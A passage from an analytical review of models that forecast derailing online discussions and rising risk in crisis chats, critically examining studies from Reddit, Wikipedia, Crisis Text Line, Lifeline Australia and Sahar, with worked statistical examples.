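Kim and colleagues cite the 62% as evidence that users consider false alarms the tool's biggest shortcoming. But when asked in the same survey to choose up to three improvements, 23 people wanted explanations of the warnings, 18 wanted the tool to catch more tense cases, and 17 wanted fewer false alerts.

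Some users also found the feedback unstable. Fourteen said that trivial edits often or very often changed the tool's assessment, and one stopped paying attention to the draft box because it "flipflopped regularly". Others noticed that the tool treated quoted words as the writer's own.

A false alarm can also make a reply worse. One participant, writing on a forum meant for changing people's views, kept rewording replies until the warning colour disappeared and later found them "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view".

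A newer model would probably raise fewer false alarms, since CRAFT had by far the highest false positive rate in the benchmark by Tran and colleagues. ConvoWizard users would not see all of CRAFT's false alarms, because the tool shows an estimate only when someone is about to reply. Tran and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may suit such tools better than the slightly more accurate Gemma2, because it has a higher recovery score. Mistral 7B scores higher because it withdraws fewer correct alarms, not because it withdraws more false ones.

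### Did the warnings change the replies?

The survey had no comparison group, so the second phase included an experiment. When a participant first replied under a post, the tool randomly showed or hid its boxes for that post, and it recorded the drafts either way. The researchers then matched each reply written with the boxes visible to one the same person wrote without them at the same level of risk, which gave 334 pairs.

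| Measure | Tense discussion, boxes hidden | Tense discussion, boxes shown | Calm discussion, boxes hidden | Calm discussion, boxes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 174 seconds | 190 seconds | 124 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Correlation between time and risk score | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Replies classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that are questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

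The differences in drafting time, formality and questions were statistically significant in tense discussions but not in calm ones, so Chang and colleagues interpret them as reactions to the warnings. This argument is weak for drafting time, because it increased by 9% in tense discussions and 7% in calm ones, and the draft box could turn red in both.

A positive correlation in the table means that the estimated risk tended to rise as people wrote. In tense discussions, the risk rose slightly when the boxes were hidden and fell slightly when they were visible, though both correlations are close to zero. In calm discussions, the risk fell in both conditions, but less when people could see the boxes.

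The increase in formality may partly reflect people learning which words the model reacts to. The measure counts nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles as formal, and pronouns, verbs and adverbs as informal. A user who removes "you" to avoid a red box therefore makes the reply more formal by this measure. One participant described avoiding "you" without changing the substance of the message.

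Because the boxes appeared in randomly chosen discussions, the experiment can provide evidence that the tool caused changes in the drafts. The evidence is limited because the replies came from only 14 volunteers, who were probably more interested in civility than most users. The statistical tests also treat replies by the same person as independent. Participants could see whether the tool was on. Habits they learned from it may also have carried over to discussions where it was off, which would make its effect look smaller.

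The study can't show whether the tool prevented derailment, because the researchers didn't measure how other people responded or how the discussions ended. A lower risk score is weak evidence of a calmer discussion when users adjust their words in response to that score.

### How Wikipedia administrators watch for trouble

Schluger and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators who moderate discussions, for about an hour each. They recruited the administrators by asking each one to recommend others, so the group may represent only one social circle.

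Wikipedia's rules do not allow administrators to block people before an offence, so early intervention is informal. Some administrators join the discussion and steer it back to the topic. Others leave a single neutral comment or remind everyone to discuss the content, not each other. One administrator found such comments ineffective because people assume that an administrator who turns up uninvited is about to punish someone.

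All nine moderators believed they could foresee derailment in at least some situations. Four were confident they could do it anywhere on Wikipedia. Another four thought they could do it only in specific contexts and with little confidence, and the ninth only on a handful of topics among people they knew. Five of the nine judged by what people wrote or their tone. The other four relied only on background facts, such as the topic, the number of participants and the editors' experience.

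The moderators' main difficulty was keeping track of so many discussions. One administrator estimated that about 60 to 65 discussions were always at risk, and found trouble mostly by chance or when someone asked for help. Wikipedia also gave moderators no easy way to follow a single discussion.

The researchers' prototype lists live discussions from eight contentious talk pages, including those on Donald Trump and COVID-19, ranked from highest to lowest estimated risk of derailing. An arrow beside each title shows how the latest comment changed the estimate. In one list of 78 discussions, a dispute over how to write Korean names in the Latin alphabet ranks first, at 0.776. Clicking a title opens the discussion and shows the estimate after each comment.

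Five administrators said the scores and arrows would help them find discussions at risk. One would open the discussions with the highest scores, while another would inspect those whose scores were rising and ignore those whose scores were falling. These are first impressions of a prototype, and the researchers did not test whether a rising score helped anyone predict an attack.

The administrators also wanted information that the list did not provide. Three asked for the age of each discussion, because one that has been silent for days is probably over. Three wanted a summary of the latest comments, since heated discussions often drift away from their titles. Five wanted details about the participants, such as their usernames or past activity.

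Some of these requests raised concerns. One administrator suggested showing how a person's comments usually score but called this "Big Brother territory". The administrator would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion, but not one that recommended blocking someone.

Several moderators also wanted to know which comment would cause a derailment. This matters because some editors stay polite while pushing an agenda until someone else loses patience and insults them. Schluger and colleagues advise against using the model to assign blame or profile editors. The model learns which words tend to precede attacks, but not who provoked whom, and its errors may affect marginalised groups most.

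Another administrator disagreed with a high score because the angry editor seemed more likely to quit than to insult anyone. Losing an editor also harms Wikipedia, but CRAFT does not forecast whether editors will quit.

### Later trials and products

Researchers at Cornell have since begun a larger test of the idea. According to the *ConvoWizard* project page, Wikipedia editors in the study receive live warnings on talk pages and noticeboards. No results appear to be public.

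Nextdoor (2022), a social network for neighbourhoods, released a similar feature in the United States. Its model uses the full comment thread to predict whether a discussion may become heated. If so, neighbours see a reminder before they write a comment, with tips on setting a more empathetic tone. The company did not report a measured effect when it announced the feature.

Nextdoor does publish results for its older Kindness Reminder, which detects offensive language in a draft. Nextdoor reported in its second transparency report that people who saw the reminder in 2022 edited or withheld their post 36% of the time. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway. Nextdoor says the reminder has also suggested AI-written rewordings since 2023.

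Facebook has a tool that predicts conflict in groups and alerts their administrators. *Consequences of Conflicts in Online Conversations*, by Altenburger, Kraut and colleagues, examined what happened after group members themselves reported a conflict to an administrator. It compared 2,447 reported threads with similar unreported ones. Conflict and negative language increased after the reports, and participation fell. The reported conflicts may have been worse to begin with, and the study did not test the automatic alerts. Still, its results don't support the assumption that telling an administrator about a conflict will calm it.

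Automatic measures have had better results when they respond to comments that are already uncivil, which are easier to flag than to predict. Kernell and Noh (2026), in *The AI Referee*, studied over 39 million comments on Naver News, a large South Korean site, before and after it introduced two automated systems for flagging incivility. The share of uncivil comments fell significantly, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

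### What an error costs

The same forecast can serve as a hint to a participant, a way to rank conversations for moderators, or a trigger for automatic action, such as locking a thread. The consequences of an error differ between these uses.

| Use | False alarm | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hint to a participant | Extra drafting time, perhaps a weaker argument, and less trust in later hints | The user writes as they would have without the tool |
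| Ranking for moderators | Time spent reading, and perhaps an unwelcome comment from an administrator | The discussion stays low on the list, where moderators may not look |
| Automatic intervention | People lose a civil discussion before anyone has checked it | The attack appears, and moderators respond afterwards |

A simple calculation shows how these costs should affect the threshold. Let p be the probability of an attack, B the benefit of acting if an attack is coming, and C the harm of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

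p > C / (B + C)

The threshold is 0.2 if a useful hint does four times as much good as a needless one does harm, and 0.8 if wrongly locking a thread does four times as much harm as rightly locking one does good. These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. ConvoWizard's threshold of 0.55 came from the original CRAFT paper, not from an estimate of how much warnings harm users.

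The calculation also requires accurate probabilities. CRAFT was trained on conversations, half of which derail, so its estimates are probably too high for ordinary discussions. This is less of a problem for a ranking, which only has to put the riskier discussions first. Moderators can then read as many as they have time for, and a person checks each case before anyone in the discussion is affected.

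Automatic intervention has no such check. If one conversation in 20 derailed and Gemma2 locked threads automatically, about nine in ten locked threads would have stayed civil, even if the model delayed some alarms. Schluger and colleagues warn that frequent errors of this kind could discourage people from speaking at all. Tran and colleagues advise using these models alongside human supervision, not fully autonomously. In conversations with AI assistants, a mistaken alert to relatives or the police could do more harm than a locked thread and be harder to undo.

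## Crisis Text Line and Lifeline Australia: emotional change during a crisis chat

Crisis services must decide when to call an ambulance or the police for someone they know only through text. According to slides from Crisis Text Line (2023), it held 1.3 million conversations in 2022, and its supervisors judge that less than 1% of conversations require emergency services. Tripodi and colleagues, who work there, hope that better counselling could prevent some of these interventions, which they describe as restrictive or potentially harmful.

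An affective trajectory should be more useful in a crisis chat than in a Wikipedia dispute, because the chat is meant to calm the person. Researchers at these services also measure emotion directly, message by message.

### How BERT-EV scores a message

Crisis Text Line's model, BERT-EV, scores each message's valence from 0 to 1 and was trained partly on synthetic messages. The researchers took words from the AFINN list and asked GPT-3.5 to use them in sentences that a person of a given age and reading level might text during or after a crisis. They gave each sentence the rating of its AFINN word, so the synthetic data has some of the weaknesses of word lists. One training message begins "Feeling really lost and scared" but has a score of 0.6, above neutral, probably because its AFINN word was a hopeful one later in the sentence.

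BERT-EV's agreement of 0.64 with human raters is a rank correlation, based on whether the model and the raters put each possible pair of messages in the same order. A value of 0.64 means they ordered roughly 82% of pairs the same way, compared with roughly 76% for VADER's 0.52.

Half of the Reddit messages in that test had average ratings between 0.46 and 0.58, which is close to neutral. Most messages from people in crisis are far more negative. BERT-EV did better than VADER and the small Llama model on the most negative quarter of the Reddit messages, but that quarter includes every message rated below 0.46. The service cannot show its own messages to outside raters, and its staff have not yet rated them for a proper test.

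BERT-EV's errors on single messages are also large. Its mean squared error on held-out examples from its training data was 0.034, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18. A rise in a texter's score from 0.30 to 0.40 is smaller than the likely error in either score.

Even an accurate valence score doesn't measure danger. Tripodi and colleagues give the model's scores for several invented but typical messages, with lower scores being more negative. A message from a texter who intends to "end this for good" because life has gone down the drain scored 0.33. One from someone who has been skipping classes and can't focus scored 0.30, and one about a fight with a best friend scored 0.23. Ranking these messages from lowest score to highest would put the most urgent of the three last.

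### Testing a conversation for a trend

To decide whether a texter's mood improved, the researchers apply the Mann-Kendall trend test to the scores of that person's messages. The test compares each score with every later one and calculates

S = (pairs in which the later score is higher) − (pairs in which it is lower)

Suppose a texter sends six messages with valences of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.55.

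| Message | Valence | Later messages with a higher score | Later messages with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Total | | 13 | 2 |

S is therefore 13 − 2 = 11, out of a possible 15. If the scores came in random order, S would average 0. With n messages and no tied scores, its variance would be

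Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18

For six messages this is 28.3, so the standard deviation is 5.32. The last step is to see how far S lies from 0 in standard deviations, after subtracting 1 because S can only take whole values:

Z = (11 − 1) / 5.32 = 1.88

This trend is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a Z of at least 1.96, even though the texter's valence nearly doubled. The formula for Z is only approximate for short series, and EarthSoft's *Mann-Kendall Tests*, a guide to software for environmental data, recommends a table of exact probabilities for fewer than ten observations. The exact probability of a trend at least this strong in either direction is 5.6%, so the trend is still not significant.

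In a short chat, a trend must be almost perfect to be significant. With four messages, the minimum for the test according to PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, even an unbroken rise is not significant. With six, at most one of the 15 pairs of messages can go against the trend. With 25, about the average per texter in the grief conversations that Gong and colleagues studied, a rise in 64% of the pairs is enough. A result of "no trend" can therefore mean either that the person's mood did not change or that they sent too few messages.

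Longer chats have the opposite problem. The test assumes each score is independent of the one before, but moods linger, so ordinary drift in mood will count as a significant trend more than 5% of the time.

The test also does not measure the size of each change. Suppose another texter's scores are 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.10. S is +3, a slight upward trend, because the small rises among the first five scores outnumber the five pairs that show the drop to the last score, even though a counsellor would care most about the last message.

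### Safety plans and emergency interventions

Tripodi and colleagues ran the test on conversations with texters at imminent risk of suicide. In 59,400 of them, the texter and the counsellor worked out a safety plan. In the other 24,379, a supervisor decided that the texter needed emergency services. Valence was more likely to rise significantly in the conversations that ended in a safety plan than in the others (z = 76.87).

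That z-score is so large mainly because there were so many conversations. If it comes from the standard comparison of two proportions, the share of conversations with a rising trend differed between the groups by at most 29 percentage points. A difference of that size is useful to a service that wants to know which counselling techniques work, but the trend would still put many individual conversations in the wrong group.

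Significant declines in valence occurred in less than 1% of these conversations (fewer than 838 of 83,779), and nearly all of those ended in an emergency intervention. Such a decline is therefore a serious sign. But even if all 838 conversations had been emergencies, they would make up only 3.4% of the emergency group, so an alarm based on a significant decline would miss at least 96% of emergencies. People in crisis usually start the conversation in great distress, which leaves little room for their scores to fall.

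An alarm could instead go off when there is no rise. This would catch more emergencies, but early in a chat it would go off for everyone, since nobody can show a significant rise after four messages. Most of its alarms would also be false. Suppose it caught 80% of emergencies and went off in 40% of other conversations. If one conversation in 100 were an emergency, 10,000 conversations would produce 4,040 alarms, of which 80 would be correct, a precision of about 2%.

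The comparison is also not a forecast, because the researchers calculated each trend from the whole conversation. Someone who has just agreed on a safety plan may well express relief or thank the counsellor, so the good outcome could have caused part of the rise. A fairer test would use only the messages before the supervisor's decision and check whether adding the trend improves a prediction based on what the texter wrote.

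Tripodi and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use live scores to see where a counsellor needs support, but they do not propose using the model to make decisions or allocate resources. Crisis services have classifiers trained to find people at immediate risk.

### Lifeline Australia and the smooth average

*Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, Curll and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to track emotion in 6,618 online chats with the national crisis service from April to June 2023. The researchers, who worked with Lifeline, split each chat into thirds with equal numbers of messages and analysed only the help-seeker's messages.

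Four of their word categories came from a text analysis program called Empath, which is unrelated to the EMPATH framework of Gong and colleagues. The researchers developed the other two, distress and suicidality, with crisis workers and people who had been in crisis. In the table, d is the difference between the first and last thirds divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

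| Category | Measure | First third | Middle third | Last third | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Words per chat | 3.64 | 2.73 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Suicidality | Words per chat | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| Suffering | Empath score | 0.0134 | 0.0090 | 0.0065 | 0.49 |
| Negative emotion | Empath score | 0.0248 | 0.0228 | 0.0166 | 0.39 |
| Positive emotion | Empath score | 0.0129 | 0.0107 | 0.0106 | 0.15 |
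| Optimism | Empath score | 0.0077 | 0.0054 | 0.0068 | 0.07 |

Distress words fell by more than half, but positive words became less common too. Mazzer and colleagues suggest that people may feel hope or relief when they first reach out, and that the counsellor then turns to their problems. They also note that most people contact a crisis line to escape an intense negative state, so a lack of joy at the end doesn't mean the chat failed.

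Shorter messages may explain part of the pattern. The distress and suicidality figures are word counts, so they would fall if people wrote less towards the end, whatever their mood. Message length can't be the whole explanation, because the negative Empath scores also fell, and those depend on the proportion of words in a category. But the Empath effects are smaller than the 0.79 for distress.

Ignoring context also distorts the counts. "Plan" and "safe" are among the ten most frequent suicidality terms, so a person who agrees to a safety plan can raise the suicidality count. "Down" and "hard" are among the most common distress words, and both have many uses unrelated to distress.

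To see the change in more detail, the researchers divided each chat into nine overlapping windows and averaged the counts for each window across all chats. A straight line fitted to the nine averages for distress slopes downwards and accounts for 97% of the variation between them (R² = 0.97). Because the line is fitted to averages, it does not show how predictably distress declines within an individual chat.

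In a hypothetical group of nine people, each person's distress is either high or low, and everyone starts high. Eight people drop suddenly to low, one after each of the first eight windows, and the ninth stays high throughout. The share of people in high distress falls in a straight line from 9/9 to 1/9, with an R² of 1, even though nobody calms down gradually and one person does not calm down at all. A monitor that used the average line to predict each person's distress would misjudge all nine.

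Mazzer and colleagues acknowledge that their averages hide individual variation. They also had no record of how people felt afterwards. They included only chats with at least ten messages from the person seeking help, about a third of the 20,569 that Lifeline answered. This excludes people who gave up early, for whom the chat may have worked least well.

### How long distress lasts

In grief conversations from Crisis Text Line, Gong and colleagues found that 84.1% of texters' negative messages were followed by another negative one. If the emotion of each message depended only on the one before it, a negative spell would last about six messages on average. Positive spells would be shorter, because 32.2% of positive messages were followed by a negative one. A run of negative messages is therefore normal in these chats, and a single hopeful message is weak evidence that the crisis has passed.

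Part of this persistence may come from the labelling method, because the language model was given the five preceding messages when it labelled the emotions in each message. The researchers compared these labels with those the model gave to each message in isolation.

| Measure | With earlier messages | Message alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels (37 emotions) | 30.2% | 36.9% |
| Negative messages followed by another negative one | 84.8% | 68.4% |
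| Messages whose label differs from the previous one | 63.9% | 84.2% |
| Conversations that end on a positive emotion | 63.7% | 37.6% |

The persistence figure differs slightly from 84.1% because it comes from a separate run. Context can help a model interpret a short reply such as "yeah", but it can also lead the model to carry the emotion of one message over to the next. Gong and colleagues chose the version with context because it produced more coherent trajectories and separated texters from volunteers more clearly. That version agreed less with human labels, but this does not settle which version is better, because the human labellers also judged messages without context. Whether the labelling program uses context changes the share of conversations that appear to end well by 26 percentage points, so using that share to measure recovery involves large uncertainty.

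Converting emotions to valence adds its own errors. One of the 37 labels, "self", covers both self-doubt and self-awareness, but it receives a valence of 0.70 because the word list rates the word "self" as positive. A texter who begins to doubt themselves can therefore seem to be recovering. The model gave this label to 4.7% of texters' messages. "Longing" also counts as positive, at 0.60, although in a conversation about grief it often means missing someone who has died.

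The five trajectory shapes also depend on the researchers' choices. They stretched or compressed every conversation to the same length and set a clustering program to find five groups, which it would do whether or not five natural types exist. The groups include steady improvement from high distress and two kinds of late recovery that differ in level of distress.

These shapes are useful for describing finished conversations but hard to use during live ones. By the researchers' definition, at least 60% of the improvement in a late recovery happens in the final quarter of the conversation. Until then, the curve can look much like unresolved distress, and a live monitor can't detect when the final quarter has begun.

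Good counselling can also briefly lower a texter's valence. On average, distress rose slightly after volunteers asked a question or restated what the texter had said, and fell after they offered reassurance, suggestions or information. Gong and colleagues think questions lead people to say more about what is wrong. Questions made up 24.3% of the volunteers' messages, so an alarm that reacted to every drop in mood would often go off during good counselling.

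Synthetic conversations, which researchers use because real ones are private, reproduce these patterns poorly. When the team had leading language models write both sides of a crisis chat, 89.4% of negative messages were followed by another negative one. When two models played the texter and the volunteer, 64% of the chats ended in unresolved high distress, partly because of the rule for ending them. Tuning a monitor on such chats would make its estimates of recovery inaccurate.

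### Errors that fall on particular groups

All the texters in the grief study identified as Black or African American, and some wrote in African American Language. The model sometimes got the emotion in their messages wrong, as when it labelled the lonely parent's message hopeful. Gong and colleagues argue that such errors hardly affect their overall results, because an automatic classifier identified African American Language as the most likely variety in only about 6% of the texts.

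That argument works for averages over thousands of messages but not for an alarm, which has to be accurate for an individual texter. If the model classifies loneliness as hope, the texter's trajectory rises when they need attention. The error comes from how the person writes, so it is likely to recur throughout the conversation, and averaging over more of their messages would not remove it. The study does not report how often this happens.

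BERT-EV may have similar problems. Tripodi and colleagues used varied training sources to reduce bias, but they have not formally tested whether the model works equally well for different groups. It also handles only English.

In *Extraction of Texters' Explicit Emotion Expressions in Crisis Conversations*, Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the emotions that texters explicitly say they feel or have felt, and to ignore other mentions of emotion words. It reached an F1 score of 0.856. Across 338,924 conversations, patterns of emotional expression differed by age, so a threshold that suits adults might not suit teenagers.

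### When the next reply matters most

Knowing when a careful reply could change the outcome may help a counsellor more than knowing how the texter's mood has changed so far. In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) call these points pivotal moments and present a way to find them during a conversation. They forecast whether the texter will disengage, which means to stop replying before the conversation is over.

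Their method resembles the one that Kim and colleagues later used to delay alarms on Reddit. After each message from the texter, it works in three steps:

1. A language model trained on Crisis Text Line conversations writes ten replies that the counsellor might send.
2. A forecasting model estimates the probability of disengagement after each reply.
3. The variance of the ten estimates is the pivotal score:

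PIVₖ = Var[P(disengagement | messages 1 to k, simulated reply)]

Suppose the estimates average 0.50 at two moments. At the first, half of the replies lead to an estimate of 0.48 and half to 0.52, so the variance is 0.0004. At the second, half lead to 0.20 and half to 0.80, so the variance is 0.09. The forecast is equally uncertain at both moments, but the counsellor's reply changes it much more at the second.

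Nguyen and colleagues had no labels for pivotal moments, so they tested their method indirectly on 1,000 conversations. Counsellors took 102.0 seconds on average to reply at the 10% of moments with the highest scores and 94.5 seconds at the 10% with the lowest. Their replies were not longer at the high-scoring moments, but some of the extra time could have gone into reading, since texters often disclose something serious at these points. A simpler score, based on how much the wording of the simulated replies varied, showed no clear difference in response time. One of the researchers also compared the highest- and lowest-scoring moments in 20 conversations and judged the highest-scoring moment more pivotal in 16.

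The forecasts also changed more after pivotal moments than after others, and they were about as likely to get worse as to get better. After pivotal moments, they tended to improve in conversations that ended well and worsen in those where the texter left. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this result isn't circular, because neither the pivotal score nor the change in the forecast uses the real outcome. But forecasts from any model that is better than chance will tend to move towards the real outcome, and this model's forecasts move most where they are most sensitive to the next message. The pattern could therefore appear even if the counsellors' choices made no difference. The researchers say they have not shown cause and effect.

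The forecaster was right in 73% of test conversations. Half of the conversations in the test ended in disengagement, and the other half ended with the texter rating the counsellor as helpful. The test left out conversations that ended properly but without a good rating, and accuracy would probably be lower if they were included.

A pivotal score does not measure how much danger someone is in. Texters often wrote that they did not know what to do, or asked for advice, just before a high-scoring moment. One message that scored low said the texter had been "planning to do this for at least a week". The score may be low because most counsellors would respond to it in much the same way.

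Valence would not separate pivotal moments from others well either. "I'm not sure what to do anymore" was pivotal in one conversation, while "I already tried everything, okay?" was not in another. Both messages are negative, but the first texter still seems open to suggestions.

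## Crisis services: finding the people at immediate risk

People who contact a crisis service by chat or text may wait for a reply, and some leave before they get one. *Suicide Prevention* (GAO, 2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, covers the 988 Lifeline, the national US crisis line, from July 2022 to September 2025. Counsellors answered between 70% and 99% of chats each month, and the monthly average wait for texters ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Some people whose chats went unanswered may have changed their minds or lost their connection. In 2020, the line's predecessor answered only about 30% of chats, as Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) report in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages*.

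Many services answer people in the order they arrive. Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every minute. Someone in immediate danger who is 15th in line waits 15 minutes. If a model flags that person's first message and moves them to the front, they wait one minute, and each of the 14 people they overtake waits one minute longer. A few false alarms do little harm, but if the model flagged half of the queue, the flagged people would again wait behind one another.

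Crisis Text Line reorders its queue in this way. The service told Caring Magazine that it could identify over 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages. Its *Detecting Crisis* describes a texter who wrote during a record surge that they had just taken an overdose. The model moved the message to the top of the queue, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, the system cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The longest quarter of waits exceeded 35 minutes before the change and 11 minutes after it.

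An affective trajectory can add almost nothing at this stage because three messages contain at most two changes in valence. It could help later, when a counsellor has to judge whether a suicidal person may act within hours.

### Imminent risk at Sahar

Sahar is an Israeli chat service with about 400 trained volunteers. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,309 of its chats with people at risk of suicide. In 312 of them, the volunteer and an on-call supervisor decided during the chat that the person might attempt suicide within hours or days, and they involved the police or a child protection bureau. The researchers call these chats "imminent" and the other 2,997 "general".

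Their model counts phrases from 38 categories, drawn mostly from psychological theories of suicide and from a standard clinical interview, the Columbia scale. For example, "Death doesn't scare me" counts towards fearlessness of death. A logistic regression combines the counts from the whole chat into one score. The model reached an AUC of 0.69, with a precision of 46.7% and a recall of 49.2%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen imminent chat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen general one. Suppose two imminent chats score 0.8 and 0.4, and three general chats score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each imminent chat with each general one gives six pairs, and the imminent chat scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sahar's model ranked about 69% of pairs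 correctly.

AUC does not depend on a service's alarm threshold or on how rare imminent-risk chats are, so it cannot show what share of alarms would be correct. Precision can, but only if the test data contain a realistic share of imminent-risk chats. At Sahar, 9.4% of the chats in the study were imminent-risk. The researchers repeated each of these chats several times in the training data so that such a small group would have more influence on the model.

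Repetition in training does not inflate precision if the test chats keep their natural mix. The article describes the repetition as part of training but does not give the make-up of the test set, and the reported precision, recall and AUC are hard to reconcile with a natural mix. With 9.4% imminent chats, the precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 6%. A model that sorted chats into two groups with that recall and false positive rate, and ranked them at random within each group, would have an AUC of 0.72, which is higher than the reported 0.69.

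One explanation is that imminent chats were more common in the test set than in the full data. For the figures to be consistent, they would have to make up at least 17% of the test set, unless the model ranked chats within the piles worse than chance. If they did make up at least 17%, precision at the natural rate of 9.4% would be about 31% at best. The figures could also be averages from different runs. Either way, the 46.7% is an uncertain guide to how often an alarm at Sahar would be right.

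### Plans and emotional pain

The model's accuracy is modest, but its weights show which phrases distinguish the two groups. Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the odds of an imminent chat change when phrases of that kind become one unit more frequent and everything else stays the same. The last column comes from separate models that Levi-Belz and colleagues fitted at earlier points in the chat.

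| Phrases about | Whole chat | Earlier in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| A suicide plan with intent to act | 1.77 | 1.56 (at 25%) |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.30 | 1.33 (at 25%) |
| Tolerance of pain | 1.21 | – |
| Rigid thinking | 1.19 | 1.22 (at 55%) |
| Loneliness | 1.16 | – |
| Self-harm | 1.14 | 1.13 (at 40%) |
| Being a burden to others | 0.88 | – |
| Emotional pain | 0.87 | 0.83 (at 40%) |
| Irritability | 0.82 | – |
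| Depression | 0.81 | 0.89 (at 40%) |

The overall odds that a chat involves imminent risk are 312 to 2,997, or a 9.4% chance. Multiplying the odds by 1.77 raises the chance to 15.5%, and multiplying them by 0.81 lowers it to 7.8%. These shifts are moderate, but their direction matters for a monitor based on emotion. Chats with more talk of depression, pain or irritability were less likely to be emergencies. Loneliness was an exception among the emotional categories.

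Everyone in the comparison was already at risk of suicide, so this does not mean that emotional pain protects people. Levi-Belz and colleagues suggest that people at general risk tend to describe long-term suffering, while those in immediate danger disclose what they are about to do or have just done. There may also be less time to talk about feelings in an emergency, because the volunteer has to find out where the person is and whether they are safe.

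Distress is more informative when the comparison includes people who are not suicidal. In *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) used a similar phrase list to separate Sahar chats with suicidal thoughts from the rest. Hopelessness was associated with 24% higher odds of suicidal thoughts among women and 29% higher odds among men, and the model's AUC was 0.85. However, hopelessness does not significantly predict imminent risk. Signs of distress can therefore help a service find people who are thinking about suicide, but they are a poor way to rank those people by urgency.

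Affect scores can also miss stated suicide plans. *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records* found that the general word lists it tested assigned neither a positive nor a negative value to "overdose" and "plan". A trajectory built from such lists could stay flat while someone discloses a method. Similarly, Crisis Text Line's own valence model scored a message about a fight with a friend as more negative than one stating an intention to die.

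Searching for suicidal words would not be enough to identify the people at immediate risk. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* found that most of the suicide-related language teenagers typed on their phones did not express a current risk to the writer. A monitor also has to recognise who is speaking about whom and whether they mean it now.

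In separate models for different stages of the chat, suicidal thoughts and plans were strong predictors from the first quarter on. Other signs emerged later. Phrases about entrapment, the feeling of having no way out, had an odds ratio of 1.10 at 70% of the chat but were no longer significant at the end. Levi-Belz and colleagues conclude that volunteers, who often handle several chats at once, should keep watching for risk throughout each chat.

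These results describe change over time only in a limited sense, because each model uses the phrases counted at one point and none includes whether a person's distress is rising or falling. The odds ratios also do not show how accurate a warning would be 25% of the way through a chat, and a live system could not recognise that point anyway.

### Labels that depend on what people say

The strong result for stated plans is partly circular. When someone discloses a plan and an intention to act, Sahar's procedures usually require the volunteer to consult the supervisor, and that consultation can lead to the "imminent" label. The model learns that chats with stated plans tend to have this label, so to some extent it is predicting how the service applies its own rules.

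Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that suicidal thoughts without a plan, which do not routinely trigger a rescue, also predicted imminent chats. This is a fair point, but the problem remains because a volunteer who is already worried will ask more questions about suicide, and the answers add suicidal phrases to the transcript.

The researchers also had three psychologists classify 600 chats as non-suicidal, general or imminent without seeing the volunteers' labels. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Since the sample contained 200 chats of each kind, this means agreement on about 82% of them. The labels are therefore consistent, but the psychologists and volunteers were judging from the same words. If someone hid a plan and attempted suicide that night, both groups would probably have labeled the chat as general risk.

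The circularity is even stronger when staff complete a questionnaire during the conversation. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained language models on transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline, where operators ask callers the questions on the Columbia scale. The best models identified calls involving a method, intent or plan with an AUC of 0.91 in Arabic and 0.93 in English translation. For milder suicidal thoughts, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.87. Explicit plans were easier to find, as at Sahar, but the transcripts include the operators' questions about them. The test for the more serious category had only 60 calls. Of these, 18 were positive, and the English model found 16.

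The Dutch helpline 113 avoids staff labels by asking people to rate their own hopelessness, will to live and other feelings before and after a chat. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, used whole chats to predict whether these ratings improved. Their best model was right 68.3% of the time. A simpler model reached 57.0% when given only the beginning of long chats and 62.9% when given only the end, so much of the evidence came late. The outcome is relief rather than danger, so the source of the labels may not fully explain the lower accuracy. Still, the study suggests that prediction is harder when the labels don't come from staff judging the same conversation.

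### Single messages at a telehealth company

The system that Swaminathan and colleagues built has a narrower task. Patients of Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, can message their care team about anything from appointments to suicidal thoughts. The detector judges each message separately, without the rest of the conversation:

1. Every ten minutes, a program collects the latest messages from patients.
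2. A filter keeps those that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible" or "negative thoughts".
3. A logistic regression estimates the probability of a crisis from the words and short phrases in the message, giving more weight to those that are rare in other messages.
4. If the probability is above 1%, the system posts the message to a chat channel, where a crisis specialist reviews it.

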